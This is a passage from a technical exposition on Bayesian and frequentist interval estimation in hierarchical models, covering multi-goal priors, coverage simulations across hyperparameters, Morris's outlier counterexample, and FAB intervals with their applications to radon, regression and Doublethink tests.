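where the sum runs over all m areas. Hirose and Lahiri show that this prior meets all five goals and that no other prior does, to this order of accuracy. Datta, Rao and Smith had already derived it in 2005 to match the mean squared error alone.

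When the sampling variances are equal, the two factors cancel and leave the flat prior on A that Morris preferred. Otherwise, the flat prior misses the first goal by an amount of order 1/m, shrinking the estimates for precise areas too much and those for noisy areas too little. On 1993 poverty data for the US states, the new prior gave shrinkage factors and posterior variances closer to the classical ones than the flat prior did.

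This agreement creates a problem for anyone who takes the prior literally. The prior's formula contains Vᵢ, so an analyst would use one prior for A when estimating California and another when estimating Mississippi. But there is only one A, and a subjective Bayesian cannot hold two distributions for the same quantity.

### One interval with two justifications

Matching the posterior variance does not guarantee that a particular interval has 95% posterior probability. Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *On the Hierarchical Bayes justification of Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, address this by starting with empirical Bayes intervals whose coverage is already known to be accurate and looking for a prior that makes them credible intervals too.

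David Cox proposed a plug-in interval for this type of model in 1975. Its coverage, conditional on the hyperparameters, differs from the nominal level by an amount of order 1/m, where m is the number of areas. Two later intervals reduce the error to order m^(−3/2), so quadrupling the number of areas cuts it to about an eighth instead of a quarter. Yoshimori and Lahiri published one in 2014. Hirose published the other in 2016, in *Non-area-specific adjustment factor for second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval*, aiming for a method that needed less computation and could handle areas with unusual covariates.

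Both intervals still use a single estimate of A, but they raise it enough to make up for the variation that a plug-in interval ignores. Hirose's version multiplies the likelihood by

A^((1 + z²)/4) × (A + Vᵢ)^((7 − z²)/4),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The estimate of A therefore depends on the confidence level. For the baseball data, with shrinkage towards the group mean, this factor lowers the estimate of B from the maximum likelihood value of 0.89 to about 0.54. Every player's interval is then about 70% as wide as the classical one. With equal sampling variances, the widths do not depend on how far a player is from the mean, so these intervals do not bow outward as Morris's do.

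Sen and colleagues expand the posterior probability of such an interval in powers of 1/m and choose the prior on A that removes the error of order 1/m. Both intervals lead to the same prior. With equal sampling variances it is

πᵢ(A) ∝ A × exp{(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)²/(V + A)},

where Ŷᵢ is the regression prediction for area i. With unequal variances, it is Hirose and Lahiri's multi-goal prior multiplied by A and by a similar exponential term.

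The exponential term accounts for the missing bow. A posterior interval should be wider for an extreme unit, because uncertainty about B matters more there, but the empirical Bayes interval is not. For the two intervals to agree, the prior for an extreme unit has to put more weight on small values of A, which narrow its posterior. For Clemente, the exponential term gives values of A near zero about eight times as much weight, relative to A = V, as they would have for a player at the group mean.

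The result requires A to be positive and the sampling variances to be known and to stay within fixed positive limits. No area may have covariates so unusual that it dominates its own regression prediction. The estimate of A and its adjustment factor must satisfy some technical limits on growth and smoothness. The result also requires m to exceed p + 4, where p is the number of regression coefficients, because otherwise the posterior may not be a proper distribution.

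This reconciles the two schools less fully than the phrase "credible interval" suggests, because the function πᵢ(A) contains the observed value Yᵢ. Nobody could write it down before seeing the data, and it changes from one unit to the next. It is better described as weights that reproduce the interval than as a prior belief. Still, the calculation shows exactly what a Bayesian would have to accept to report the frequentist's interval. With equal variances, the main obstacle is the interval's constant width.

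Sen and colleagues checked the theory with 200 simulated data sets for each of several settings. With 15 areas, the intervals had an average posterior probability between 93.9% and 95.1%, and their coverage with the hyperparameters fixed was between 92.3% and 96.7%. These conditions were favourable because the sampling variances were deliberately kept small relative to A. The shrinkage factor never exceeded one third, whereas its estimates for the baseball players ranged from about one half to nine tenths.

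They also reanalysed the baseball data on a transformed scale, building three sets of intervals, two of which used each player's earlier record as covariates. Every player's true average fell inside all three of his intervals, except Munson's, which fell inside only the one without covariates. Luis Alvarado's earlier record was so unusual that his leverage, a measure of how strongly an observation determines its own prediction, was 0.9, compared with about 0.1 for the other players. This violated the condition on covariates, and the posterior probability of both his covariate-based intervals moved away from 95%.

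## Testing a procedure across the hyperparameters

Testing these intervals means counting how often they contain the true values. This is rarely possible with real data because the true values are usually unknown, and the 18 baseball players provided only 18 intervals to check. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true values and can check as many intervals as computing time allows.

### The simulation step by step

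The analyst fixes the number of units and their sampling variances Vᵢ, picks a value for each of the hyperparameters μ and A, and then follows these steps:

1. Draw a true value θᵢ for each unit from N(μ, A).
2. Draw a measurement Yᵢ for each unit from N(θᵢ, Vᵢ).
3. Compute the intervals from the measurements alone, as if μ, A and the θᵢ were unknown.
4. Count a hit for each unit whose interval contains its θᵢ.
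5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 thousands of times. Each unit's share of hits estimates its coverage at this μ and A.

The analyst then repeats these steps for other values of A and plots coverage against A. Step 3 must include estimating μ and A again from each new data set. Reusing one set of estimates would leave out the uncertainty in those estimates, which plug-in intervals ignore.

The share of hits is an estimate of the true coverage. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the estimate after n data sets is √(0.95 × 0.05/n), which is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 data sets and 0.2 for 10,000. To tell a coverage of 94.5% from 95%, the analyst needs about 7,600 data sets, which makes the difference two standard errors.

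A shortcut reduces this number. The analyst knows the true μ and A, so Bayes' theorem gives the exact distribution of θᵢ for each simulated measurement. Suppose μ = 0, A = V = 1 and a unit's measurement is 2. Its θ then follows N(1, 0.5). If the procedure gives an interval from −0.4 to 2.0, the probability that it contains θ is about 0.90, and the analyst records 0.90 instead of a hit or a miss. Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016), in *Rgbp*, a paper on the software package of that name, found that this cut the variance of the coverage estimate for one small hospital by a factor of 19, so their 1,000 data sets were as informative as 19,000 would have been with simple counting.

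Testing at a single value of μ is often enough. If a procedure shrinks normal measurements towards their group mean, adding 5 to μ shifts every true value, measurement and interval by 5, so the same intervals contain their true values. With counts of deaths, the sampling variance depends on the mean, so μ has to vary too.

A can be any number from zero upwards, so it is easier to space the test values evenly on the shrinkage factor B, which runs from 0 to 1. Morris and Tang used 100 values, from 0.005 to 0.995. Large values of A (B near 0) rarely cause trouble, because the estimates hardly shrink and the intervals are close to the classical ones. Values of A near zero matter most. If A is exactly zero and the target is known, maximum likelihood intervals have positive width only 41% of the time with 4 units, 44% with 10 and 46% with 20. Their coverage cannot exceed those figures, and it stays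 below 50% however many units there are.

Because A is unknown, the analyst can claim only the lowest coverage on the plot as the confidence level. If the errors are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval with 90% coverage is 16% too short, one with 60% coverage is less than half as wide as it should be, and one with 98.5% coverage is about 24% wider than necessary. The analyst should also compare widths, because the classical interval Y ± 1.96√V has exactly 95% coverage at every A and would pass the test even though it doesn't use the other units.

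A narrow miss and a wide miss lower coverage equally. Morris and Tang therefore also averaged (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²/sᵢ², the squared error of each estimate divided by its stated variance. An average above 1 means the stated variances are too small.

### Fifteen heart transplant hospitals

Christiansen and Morris (1997) applied this kind of test to death counts like those from heart transplant hospitals. From October 1987 to December 1989, 131 US hospitals transplanted 3,646 hearts, or about 28 each. If one patient in ten died within a month, a typical hospital would have about three deaths, and chance alone would often change that number by one or two. This makes the variation between hospitals hard to separate from noise, and methods that rely on a single estimate of that variation do badly.

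In a test of six methods on 15 simulated hospitals, the two Bayesian methods came close to 95% coverage and the other four reached only 60% to 90%. According to Morris, one of the Bayesian methods used the program BUGS with its default prior, and the other accurately approximated a Bayesian analysis whose prior resembled Stein's harmonic prior.

The four that fell short were maximum likelihood, restricted maximum likelihood and two multilevel regression techniques for data such as counts. Restricted maximum likelihood averages over the regression coefficients before it estimates the variance between units. This accounts for uncertainty about the mean, but the method still gives a single estimate of the variance.

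The two Bayesian methods used different priors and both did well, so the improvement probably came mainly from averaging over the hyperparameters. The results do not show that every prior would work, and later tests of the normal model found that one commonly used prior performs inadequately.

### Coverage of the flat prior on A

Morris and Tang tested intervals from the flat prior on A with 4, 10 and 20 units, equal sampling variances and a known target. They drew 1,000 data sets at each of 100 values of B. The lowest coverage was 94.5%, with 20 units and B = 0.4. Coverage rose well above 95% as A approached zero, where the coverage of the maximum likelihood intervals fell below 50%. The density-maximization adjustment gives slightly wider intervals, and their coverage stayed at or above 95% everywhere, within simulation error.

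Morris and Tang approximated the posterior intervals by adding and subtracting 1.96 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean, as if the posterior were normal. It is actually skewed, especially for units with extreme measurements. The skew matters less in this test because it runs in opposite directions for high and low measurements, so averaging over the data cancels much of its effect.

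Unequal variances are harder to study. Morris and Tang's example had ten units, five with a sampling variance of 0.55 and five with 5.5, all shrunk towards an estimated mean. They tested only the adjustment, because the exact calculation takes too long to repeat so often. Coverage again met or exceeded 95%, within simulation error, and was far above 95% for the noisy units when A was small. Morris and Tang suggest that a prior flat on √A, which favours smaller values of A, might remedy this. The test used only 100 data sets at each of 50 values of A, so a shortfall of half a percentage point could have gone undetected.

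Morris and Lysy ran a larger test based on the 31 New York hospitals, whose sampling variances differ by a factor of about 20. They simulated 20,000 data sets at each of 15 values of A and plotted a separate coverage curve for every hospital. No curve fell below 94.5%. Most had a minimum about half a percentage point below 95%, where the average shrinkage was near 0.6, and rose above 95% as A approached zero. In the same simulations, every hospital's estimate had a smaller mean squared error than its raw measurement at all 15 values of A, with the greatest improvement for the noisiest hospitals.

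Morris and Lysy acknowledge that nobody has proved this for every pattern of sampling variances. Morris or his co-authors also ran all of these tests, and Morris favours the prior they tested. This matters less for simulations than for most evidence, because anyone can rerun them.

### Rgbp and the danger of checking one value

Tak and colleagues built the test into Rgbp, a free R package that fits two-level models to normal measurements, Poisson counts or binomial successes using the density-maximization adjustment. After fitting a model, the user can call the `coverage` function, which simulates data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and reports the coverage for every unit. The approximation is fast enough to make fitting the model a thousand times practical.

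One example uses deaths after coronary bypass surgery at the 31 New York hospitals, with a known statewide death rate of 3%. For counts, the shrinkage factor is r/(r + n), where n is the hospital's number of patients and r is the weight given to the state rate, measured in patients. The fitted r is 684, so the estimated death rate shrinks 91% of the way to the state rate for a hospital with 67 patients and 34% for one with 1,340. In 1,000 simulated data sets, estimated coverage was at least 95% for every hospital and averaged 95.5%.

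By default, the function simulates only at the fitted hyperparameters, which can be imprecise. Another example comes from randomized experiments that the Educational Testing Service ran in eight schools to see whether coaching raised scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors from 9 to 18. Rgbp's fitted A is 118, and coverage at that value is between 95.9% and 96.7% for every school. But eight schools are too few to estimate A precisely, and two standard deviations either side of the estimate, on the logarithmic scale that Rgbp uses, span about 12 to 1,150.

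Tak (2016), in *Frequency Coverage Properties of a Uniform Shrinkage Prior Distribution*, tested the schools model at ten values of A, with 1,000 data sets for each. He compared the flat prior with the uniform shrinkage prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(V₀ + A)², which makes the shrinkage factor V₀/(V₀ + A) equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A common choice for V₀ is the harmonic mean of the sampling variances, here 132.6. His intervals ran from the 2.5% to the 97.5% point of the posterior, so they allowed for its skew. The table shows seven of his ten values.

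| True A | Coverage, uniform shrinkage prior | Coverage, flat prior on A |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| 44 | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| 108 | 94.4% | 96.5% |
| 162 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| 398 | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| 752 | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| 2,520 | 94.3% | 95.0% |

Near the fitted value of 118, the uniform shrinkage prior falls short of 95% by less than one point, which many analysts would accept. At A = 398, well within the range the data allow, the shortfall is 2.4 points. If the fitted value had been 44, a check at that value alone would have shown 96.7% and not revealed the shortfall. The flat prior never falls below 95% in this test.

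The uniform shrinkage prior puts more weight near A = 0 than the flat prior does, so it shrinks more and gives shorter intervals. When Tak made the uniform shrinkage prior almost flat by raising V₀ to 10,000 times its usual value, the coverage was nearly identical to the flat prior's. Rgbp users can run a similar check by supplying their own values of A to the coverage function. Testing values across the plausible range, including some near zero, would give most of the information in Tak's full comparison.

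### Why this counts as a frequentist test

This test draws new parameters each time. Neyman's own repetitions also ran over different problems, although a reader of statistics textbooks might object that a frequentist holds θ fixed. Berger distinguishes four ideas that people call frequentism, and they differ in what is repeated.

*Empirical frequentism* concerns repeated practical use. Over many real problems, the average accuracy that a method achieves should be no lower than the average accuracy that its users report. For intervals C₁, C₂, … with stated confidence 1 − αᵢ, the ideal is that

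(1/N) Σ [(1 − αᵢ) − 1(Cᵢ contains θᵢ)] → 0 as N grows,

where 1(·) is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Berger calls this principle the gold standard for frequentist evaluation.

*Procedural frequentism* evaluates a method by imagined repetitions of a single problem, with the model and θ fixed. Textbook coverage is defined this way, and it also satisfies the empirical principle, because a guarantee that holds at every θ holds across a series of different problems.

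Other procedural guarantees do not carry over. Suppose a drug company tests in a fixed order whether a drug relieves pain, lowers blood pressure and reduces weight. It tests each effect at the 5% level and stops at the first non-significant result. The probability of making any false claim is at most 5%, however many effects are on the list. But Berger doubts that anyone who got 100 successes this way, for very different effects, would bet that all 100 were real. He shows that the procedure violates the empirical principle.

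*Computational frequentism* requires only that a method use some average over data that could have occurred, as a p-value does. Berger finds this unconvincing. An analyst once wrote to him about 4 successes in 20 trials, having tested a success probability of 0.5 against higher values. The p-value was 0.999, which the analyst took as overwhelming evidence for 0.5, although 4 successes in 20 trials is strong evidence against both hypotheses.

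A *conditional frequentist* wants a procedure that performs well in the long run and a report of its accuracy that is sensible for the observed data. In Berger's example, each of two observations equals θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. The estimate of θ is their average if they differ and their common value minus 1 if they agree. This estimate is right 75% of the time overall, but it is certain to be right when the observations differ and right only half the time when they agree. A conditional frequentist would report 100% confidence in the first case and 50% in the second, and these reports also average 75%.

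The test across the hyperparameters fits the empirical principle. A statistician may analyse one group of hospitals after another, each with its own μ and A. If a procedure has at least 95% coverage at every μ and A, it also has at least 95% coverage over the whole series, provided that the parameters in each group behave like draws from a normal distribution. Berger likewise places empirical Bayes analysis under empirical frequentism. The long run consists of groups rather than units, because all the intervals in one group depend on the same estimates of μ and A and tend to cover or miss their parameters together.

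People often look only at the top-ranked unit, so the conditional view suggests checking coverage for that unit too. Suppose ten units have the same true value and V = 1. The classical interval Y ± 1.96 has 95% coverage over all ten, but only 78% for the unit with the highest measurement, because that measurement is usually above the true value. An interval from the correct prior has 95% probability for each data set, whichever unit ranks first. With estimated hyperparameters, the analyst can use the same simulation to measure coverage separately for the top-ranked unit.

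### Drawing parameters from outside the family

All the tests of the normal model described here drew the true values from the family that the procedure assumes. Tak states this assumption explicitly, and Tak and colleagues distinguish their check from tests of whether the two-level model suits the data. A sceptic can reasonably say that these simulations show only that the calculations are right if the model is correct.

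Changing step 1 addresses part of this objection. The analyst draws the θᵢ from a distribution with the same mean and variance but a different shape, and keeps the procedure in step 3 the same. The new shape might have heavier tails, two clusters or a few extreme units.

With very many units, no simulation is needed, because the estimates of μ and A are almost exact. Let T be a unit's distance from the mean in standard deviations, (θ − μ)/√A, and let Z be its standardized measurement error. Divided by its standard deviation, the error of the shrinkage estimate is

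√B × T − √(1 − B) × Z,

and a 95% interval misses when this is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If T is normal, the expression is standard normal and coverage is 95%. As B increases, T receives more weight, so the shape of its distribution matters more.

The table gives the coverage for two alternatives. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The last column shows the lowest possible coverage across all distributions with the same mean and variance.

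| Shrinkage factor B | Normal | Laplace | Worst shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| 0.50 | 95% | 94.7% | 92.9% |
| 0.67 | 95% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 94.2% | 88.3% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 94.0% | 85.4% |

Average coverage is lowest when most units are exactly at the mean and the rest are at two points, one on each side, between about 2.4 and 3.6 standard deviations away. Few real populations look like that, and moderately heavy tails lower average coverage by at most one percentage point. The assumed family therefore matters little for average coverage when shrinkage is mild, and somewhat more when it is strong. With few units, errors in estimating μ and A lower coverage further, and the analyst has to find the coverage by simulation.

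A relationship between the true values and the sampling variances can reduce coverage more than a wrong shape does. Suppose small hospitals have a shrinkage factor of 0.8 and their true values are centred one between-hospital standard deviation below the target. Their intervals then cover the true values only about 85% of the time, even though every distribution is normal. Including hospital size in the regression would fix this, but a simulation in which size plays no role would not reveal the problem.

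Average coverage can also be high while the intervals fail for the units that matter most. In the earlier case, 99 parameters in 100 are exactly 0, the rest are 10 or −10, and V = 1. With very many units, the normal model estimates B as 0.5, and its intervals contain the true value 98.4% of the time overall but almost never for the units at 10 or −10.

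## When coverage must hold for every parameter value

If coverage only has to be right on average over units drawn from N(μ, A), high coverage for most units can make up for almost no coverage for a few. The frequentist end of Morris's model doesn't allow this, even when one unit lies far from the rest.

### One outlier among a hundred

Morris gave a counterexample to his own intervals. In it, all the parameters are equal except one, which exceeds the others by √(kV). With k = 100 and V = 1, this is the earlier case of 99 parameters at 0 and one at 10.

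Noise contributes about 99 to S, the sum of squared deviations, and the outlier contributes another 99. Morris's estimate of A is then 198/99 − 1 = 1, and his estimate of B is (97/99) × 1/2 = 0.49. The outlier's measurement is about 10, which is 9.9 above the group mean, so the estimate of its true value is 0.49 × 9.9 = 4.85 lower, or about 5.15. His formula gives a variance of 0.515 plus 0.485 for not knowing B, or exactly 1. The 95% interval runs from 3.19 to 7.11, which misses the true value of 10. The interval reaches 10 only if the measurement is about 2.7 standard errors too high, which happens less than 1% of the time.

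More units make this worse. When S takes its expected value, the outlier's estimate moves (k − 3)/(2√k) standard errors from its measurement, which is 2.2 standard errors with 25 units and 9.9 with 400. The interval's half-width stays at 1.96 standard errors, so it is as wide as the classical interval but centred in the wrong place. Morris replied that such an arrangement of parameters is unlikely if they are independent draws from one normal distribution.

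### Who needs coverage for each unit

Some users only need the average. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) gives the example of an insurer that charges the same premium to everyone who made a certain number of claims. The right premium depends on the average accident rate of those people, which the insurer can estimate very precisely with enough policyholders. But however many students take a test, the interval for one student's ability can shrink to nothing only if that student answers more questions.

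The outlying groups in Hoff's examples are students of low ability and counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Small outlying units are especially prone to low coverage because their estimates shrink most. Suppose μ and A are known, and the shrinkage factor is 0.8 for a small hospital and 0.2 for a large one. If both have true values two between-hospital standard deviations from the mean, the 95% credible interval covers the small hospital's value 65% of the time and the large one's 88%. At three standard deviations, the figures are 5% and 76%.

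### Collecting more data on the same parameter

More data on a single unit bring credible intervals close to their nominal coverage, under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Suppose n independent observations share one θ. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ. The maximum likelihood estimate varies around the true θ with the same variance, so a 95% credible interval covers θ nearly 95% of the time.

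The theorem requires a correct and smooth sampling model, a fixed number of parameters, positive information at the true θ, and data that can eventually distinguish the true value from others. The prior must also have a continuous, positive density around the true value, which rules out a point prior at any other value. If the sampling model is wrong, the posterior may still become normal, but its variance can be wrong, and then its intervals don't have their stated coverage.

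The table applies this to the running example, with the prior N(0, 1) and n measurements of variance 1.

| Number of measurements | Coverage at θ = 3 | Coverage at θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% |
| 10 | 86% | 13% |
| 100 | 94% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 94.9% | 93.9% |

Coverage approaches 95% at each fixed θ, but for any n, it is low at values of θ far enough from the prior mean. With 100 measurements, coverage at θ = 30 is about 15%. The theorem also doesn't resolve Morris's counterexample, because each new unit adds a new parameter. Improving coverage for the outlying hospital requires more patients from that hospital.

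Credible bounds reach nominal coverage faster under some priors than others. Under most smooth priors, the coverage of a one-sided credible bound for a single parameter has an error of order 1/√n. In 1963 B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed that a prior density proportional to √I(θ), which Jeffreys had proposed on other grounds, reduces the error to order 1/n. Statisticians call such a prior a matching prior.

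Suppose five light bulbs have exponentially distributed lifetimes with mean θ. The matching prior is 1/θ, and its 95% bounds on θ have exactly 95% coverage. Under a flat prior, the 95% lower bound covers θ only 88.5% of the time and the upper bound 98.7%. Even with 50 bulbs, the flat prior's lower bound covers θ only 93.4% of the time. With discrete data, coverage can be off even under the matching prior. For a success probability estimated from 50 trials, the coverage of the matching prior's interval can fall to 88.4% for some values of that probability.

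*Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) argues that a Bayesian who wants nominal coverage has to choose the prior to achieve it, which can leave no room for real prior information. For a normal measurement with unit variance, the Fisher information is the same at every θ, so the matching prior is flat and the 95% credible interval is Y ± 1.96.

### Choosing the shortest interval with exact coverage

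In 1963, John Pratt found a way to use an informative prior without giving up exact coverage. Among all interval rules with 95% coverage at every θ, he chose the one with the smallest average width under the prior. In *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, Yu and Hoff (2016) call such intervals "frequentist, assisted by Bayes", or FAB.

To build any interval with exact 95% coverage, the analyst takes each possible value of θ and chooses a range of measurements that has probability 95% when that value is true. The interval for an observed Y then contains every θ whose range includes Y. It contains the true θ exactly when Y falls in the true θ's range, which happens 95% of the time.

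The classical interval leaves 2.5% of the probability below each range and 2.5% above it. The analyst can instead put a share s(θ) of the 5% in the lower tail and the rest in the upper tail. The share can vary with θ, and coverage is 95% whatever the shares are.

The prior determines the best shares. The width of an interval is the total length of the θ values it contains. Its average under the prior is therefore the integral, over all θ, of the probability that Y falls in the range for θ, when Y comes from the marginal distribution m(y). The analyst can minimize that probability separately for each θ while keeping the range's probability at 95% when θ is true. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about hypothesis tests, the best range contains the measurements for which f(y | θ)/m(y) is largest. For a normal prior, the best share solves

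z(αs) − z(α(1 − s)) = 2√V(θ − μ)/A,

where z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, and α is 5% here. If A is very large, the right-hand side is close to zero, s is close to one half, and the interval is close to the classical one.

In the running example, m(y) is N(0, 2), and the ratio f(y | θ)/m(y) peaks at y = 2θ and is symmetric about that point, so the best range of y values for each θ is centred on 2θ. The credible interval Y/2 ± 1.386 likewise contains θ whenever Y is within 2.772 of 2θ. The FAB interval replaces the constant 2.772 with a distance that gives 95% coverage at each θ, such as 1.96 at θ = 0, 2.65 at θ = 1 and 4.64 at θ = 3. At θ = 1, the range runs from −0.65 to 4.65, and more than 99% of the error probability is in the lower tail.

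| Measurement Y | Credible interval | FAB interval | Classical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 to 1.39 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| 2 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 0.02 to 3.64 | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| 4 | 0.61 to 3.39 | 0.78 to 5.64 | 2.04 to 5.96 |

The FAB interval's average width is 3.34 at θ = 0, equals the classical interval's 3.92 when θ is about 2.4, and reaches 4.87 at θ = 4. Averaged over the prior, its width is 3.44, which is 12% less than the classical width. The credible interval is 29% narrower than the classical one, so most of its advantage in width depends on allowing coverage to fall at some values of θ. Like the procedures in the complete class theorem, the FAB interval minimizes an average loss under a prior, but only among rules with exact coverage.

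The prior affects only how the 5% is divided between the tails, so a wrong prior can't reduce coverage. But it can make the interval much wider. If the analyst uses N(0, 1) and θ is actually 10, the average width is about 8.9, more than twice the classical width. The guarantee still depends on the sampling model, which here assumes normal errors.

### Learning the prior from the other groups

Yu and Hoff suggest two reasons why few people adopted Pratt's interval. It requires a known sampling variance, and the user has to supply a prior. They solve the first problem by replacing the normal distribution with the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the variance. With many groups, the prior can come from the data. For group j, the analyst estimates μ and A from all the other groups and uses N(μ, A) with those estimates as the prior.

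Leaving out group j preserves the guarantee because the estimates from the other groups are independent of group j's data. Given any estimates, the interval for group j has 95% coverage, so it also has 95% coverage when averaged over the estimates. This holds even if the estimates are poor or the true values are far from normally distributed. Using group j's own data would break the argument, because the same noise would affect both the measurement and how the error is divided.

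For m groups, the analyst has to fit the model m times. Burris and Hoff point out that when there are many groups, one fit to all the data gives nearly the same result, because each group has little influence on the estimates. Coverage is then very close to 95% but no longer exact.

In Morris's counterexample, the outlier's prior comes from 99 units with identical true values, so the estimate of A is close to zero. All of the error for values above the group mean then goes into the lower tail, and the interval runs from roughly the group mean to Y + 1.64, about 0 to 11.6. It covers the true value 95% of the time but is three times as wide as the classical interval. The priors for the other 99 units include the outlier, which raises their estimate of A to about 1, and their intervals average about 3.34 in width. Averaged over all 100 units, the intervals are about 13% narrower than the classical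 ones. The outlying hospital's interval shows that the hospital differs from the others but gives little information about how much.

### Gains in real data

Yu and Hoff's main example uses radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. They built intervals for the 82 counties with at least two homes. The FAB interval was narrower than the usual t-interval in 77 of them, and the t-intervals were 30% wider on average. The five exceptions had moderate or large samples, and their sample means were some distance from the overall average.

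They then simulated 10,000 data sets, using the observed county means and variances as the true ones. The average widths were 2.28 for the t-intervals, 1.60 for the FAB intervals and 1.61 for ordinary empirical Bayes intervals. Coverage of the empirical Bayes intervals ranged from 91% to 98% across counties, while the FAB intervals have 95% coverage in every county by construction.

In this case, exact coverage did not increase the average width. The smallest samples probably account for much of the gain. With two homes, a t-interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side. If the whole 5% goes into one tail, as it nearly does for a county close to the overall mean, the figure drops to 6.3. Larger samples gain less, as the 12% reduction in the running example suggests.

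Hoff and Yu (2017), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for linear regression coefficients*, apply the method to regression, where the coefficient estimates are usually correlated. They divide the data into three statistically independent parts, one each for the coefficient's estimate, the error variance and the prior. This division requires more observations than coefficients.

One data set relates a protein's binding strength at 287 DNA segments to scores for 195 short DNA patterns, called motifs. The FAB intervals were shorter for 189 of the 195 coefficients and averaged 85% of the usual width. Twelve FAB intervals and eleven of the usual intervals excluded zero, but only seven coefficients had intervals that excluded zero in both cases. The prior therefore affects which findings an analyst reports, even though it doesn't affect coverage. In a study of diabetes progression with 442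 patients and 64 coefficients, the FAB intervals averaged 86% of the usual width. Hoff and Yu used separate priors for main effects, squared terms and interactions. The intervals for the main effects hardly changed, and the others shortened by about 16%.

They also compared FAB with a method by Zhang and Zhang that assumes most coefficients are zero. In simulations based on the motif data, the Zhang and Zhang intervals were about half as wide as the usual ones. Their coverage stayed between 93.8% and 96.1% when most true coefficients were zero. When that assumption failed, coverage differed significantly from 95% for 183 of the 195 coefficients and was far too low for the large ones. The FAB intervals in that simulation kept their coverage and averaged 88% of the usual width.

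*FAB-PPI* (2025) extends the idea to prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of measured outcomes with a larger set predicted by a machine-learning model. The prior describes how accurate the predictions are. Heavy tails limit the harm if the prior is wrong. With such a prior, m(y) is nearly flat far from the prior's centre, so the best ranges are nearly symmetric around θ and the interval is close to the classical one.

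*Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) constructs confidence sets from the posteriors that generative models produce for scientific data, using the same principle as Pratt. A set excludes a value θ only if its posterior density is among the lowest 5% of the densities θ would have across datasets generated with that θ. These sets have 95% coverage at every θ, whatever the prior. If the prior matches the distribution of the true values, they are also smaller on average than any other valid confidence sets.

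### Controlling both kinds of error in a test

*Doublethink* (Fryer, Arning and Wilson, 2025) combines the two guarantees for hypothesis tests in a regression where the analyst doesn't know which of many variables affect the outcome. A Bayesian can average over all possible models. The posterior odds that a variable matters are the total posterior probability of the models that include it, divided by the total for those that don't. The same calculation works for a group of variables. Declaring an effect only when the odds are at least τ keeps the Bayesian false discovery rate at or below 1/(1 + τ), or 10% if τ is 9, but this guarantee depends on the prior.

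Fryer and colleagues show that the same tests also control the familywise error rate, the probability of making at least one false claim, whatever the true coefficients are. The combined hypothesis that none of the variables with zero coefficients has an effect implies every other true null hypothesis, so its posterior probability is no higher than theirs and the odds against it are no lower. If the analyst rejects any true null hypothesis, the odds against the combined hypothesis are therefore also at least τ, and it is rejected too. The probability of any false claim is then at most the probability of rejecting the combined hypothesis.

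This argument doesn't show how large that probability is. For large samples, Fryer and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit,

P(χ²₁ ≥ 2 log(τ/x)), with x = pω√(h/(n + h)).

Here p is the number of variables, ω is the prior odds that each one matters, and h measures how tightly the prior concentrates the effects around zero. With 15 variables, ω = 0.1, h = 1, 145 observations and τ = 9, the formula gives a familywise error rate of about 0.3%, while the Bayesian false discovery rate is 10%. For a fixed τ, the familywise error rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

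They applied the method to 15 of 49 blood measurements that might affect macular degeneration, an eye disease, using 145 genetic variants as the observations. Two cholesterol measures had the highest odds of mattering, 1.75 and 0.58, but neither was significant after adjustment for all 49 measurements. The odds that at least one of the two matters were 89, with an adjusted p-value of 0.001. The two measures have a correlation of 0.82, so the data support an effect from the pair but don't show which one is responsible. *Identifying direct risk factors in UK Biobank* (Arning, Fryer and Wilson, 2026) applies the method to 1,912 possible risk factors for hospitalization with COVID-19 in 201,917 people.

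The frequentist guarantee is weaker than the one for FAB intervals. Like the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the formula holds for each fixed set of coefficients as the sample grows, but at any sample size it can be inaccurate for some coefficients. The main problem arises when a variable with no effect is highly correlated with one that has a small effect. In simulations, the familywise error rate was about five times the predicted rate with 145 observations and still about three times the predicted rate with 14,500. Testing highly correlated variables only as a group removed most of the excess. Fryer and colleagues also recommend treating any p-value above 0.025 as not significant.

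### Coverage and the data in hand

A Bayesian can object that even exact coverage describes the rule before the data arrive. In the running example, the classical interval for Y = 4 had a posterior probability of only 48%.

The FAB interval largely avoids this problem when the prior is right. Its posterior probability is 98% at Y = 0, 92% at Y = 2 and 96% at Y = 4, and never falls below about 92%.

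The objection has more force in other problems. Suppose θ is the ratio of two means and the denominator may be close to zero. Any rule with guaranteed coverage must then return an unbounded set for some data. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* acknowledges that, with some data, a frequentist may be able to give finite intervals only up to a certain level of confidence. The whole number line is certain to contain θ, so calling it a 95% interval is a poor description of what the analyst knows.

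Frequentists reply that a probability given the observed data is only as reliable as the prior. If the analyst treats Morris's interval for the outlier as a posterior, the probability that the true value is 10 or more is less than one in a million, even though the true value is 10. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the calculation, but guaranteed coverage at every θ protects against it. An analyst who trusts the prior can still report the FAB interval's posterior probability alongside its coverage.

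## Committing to one top-level prior

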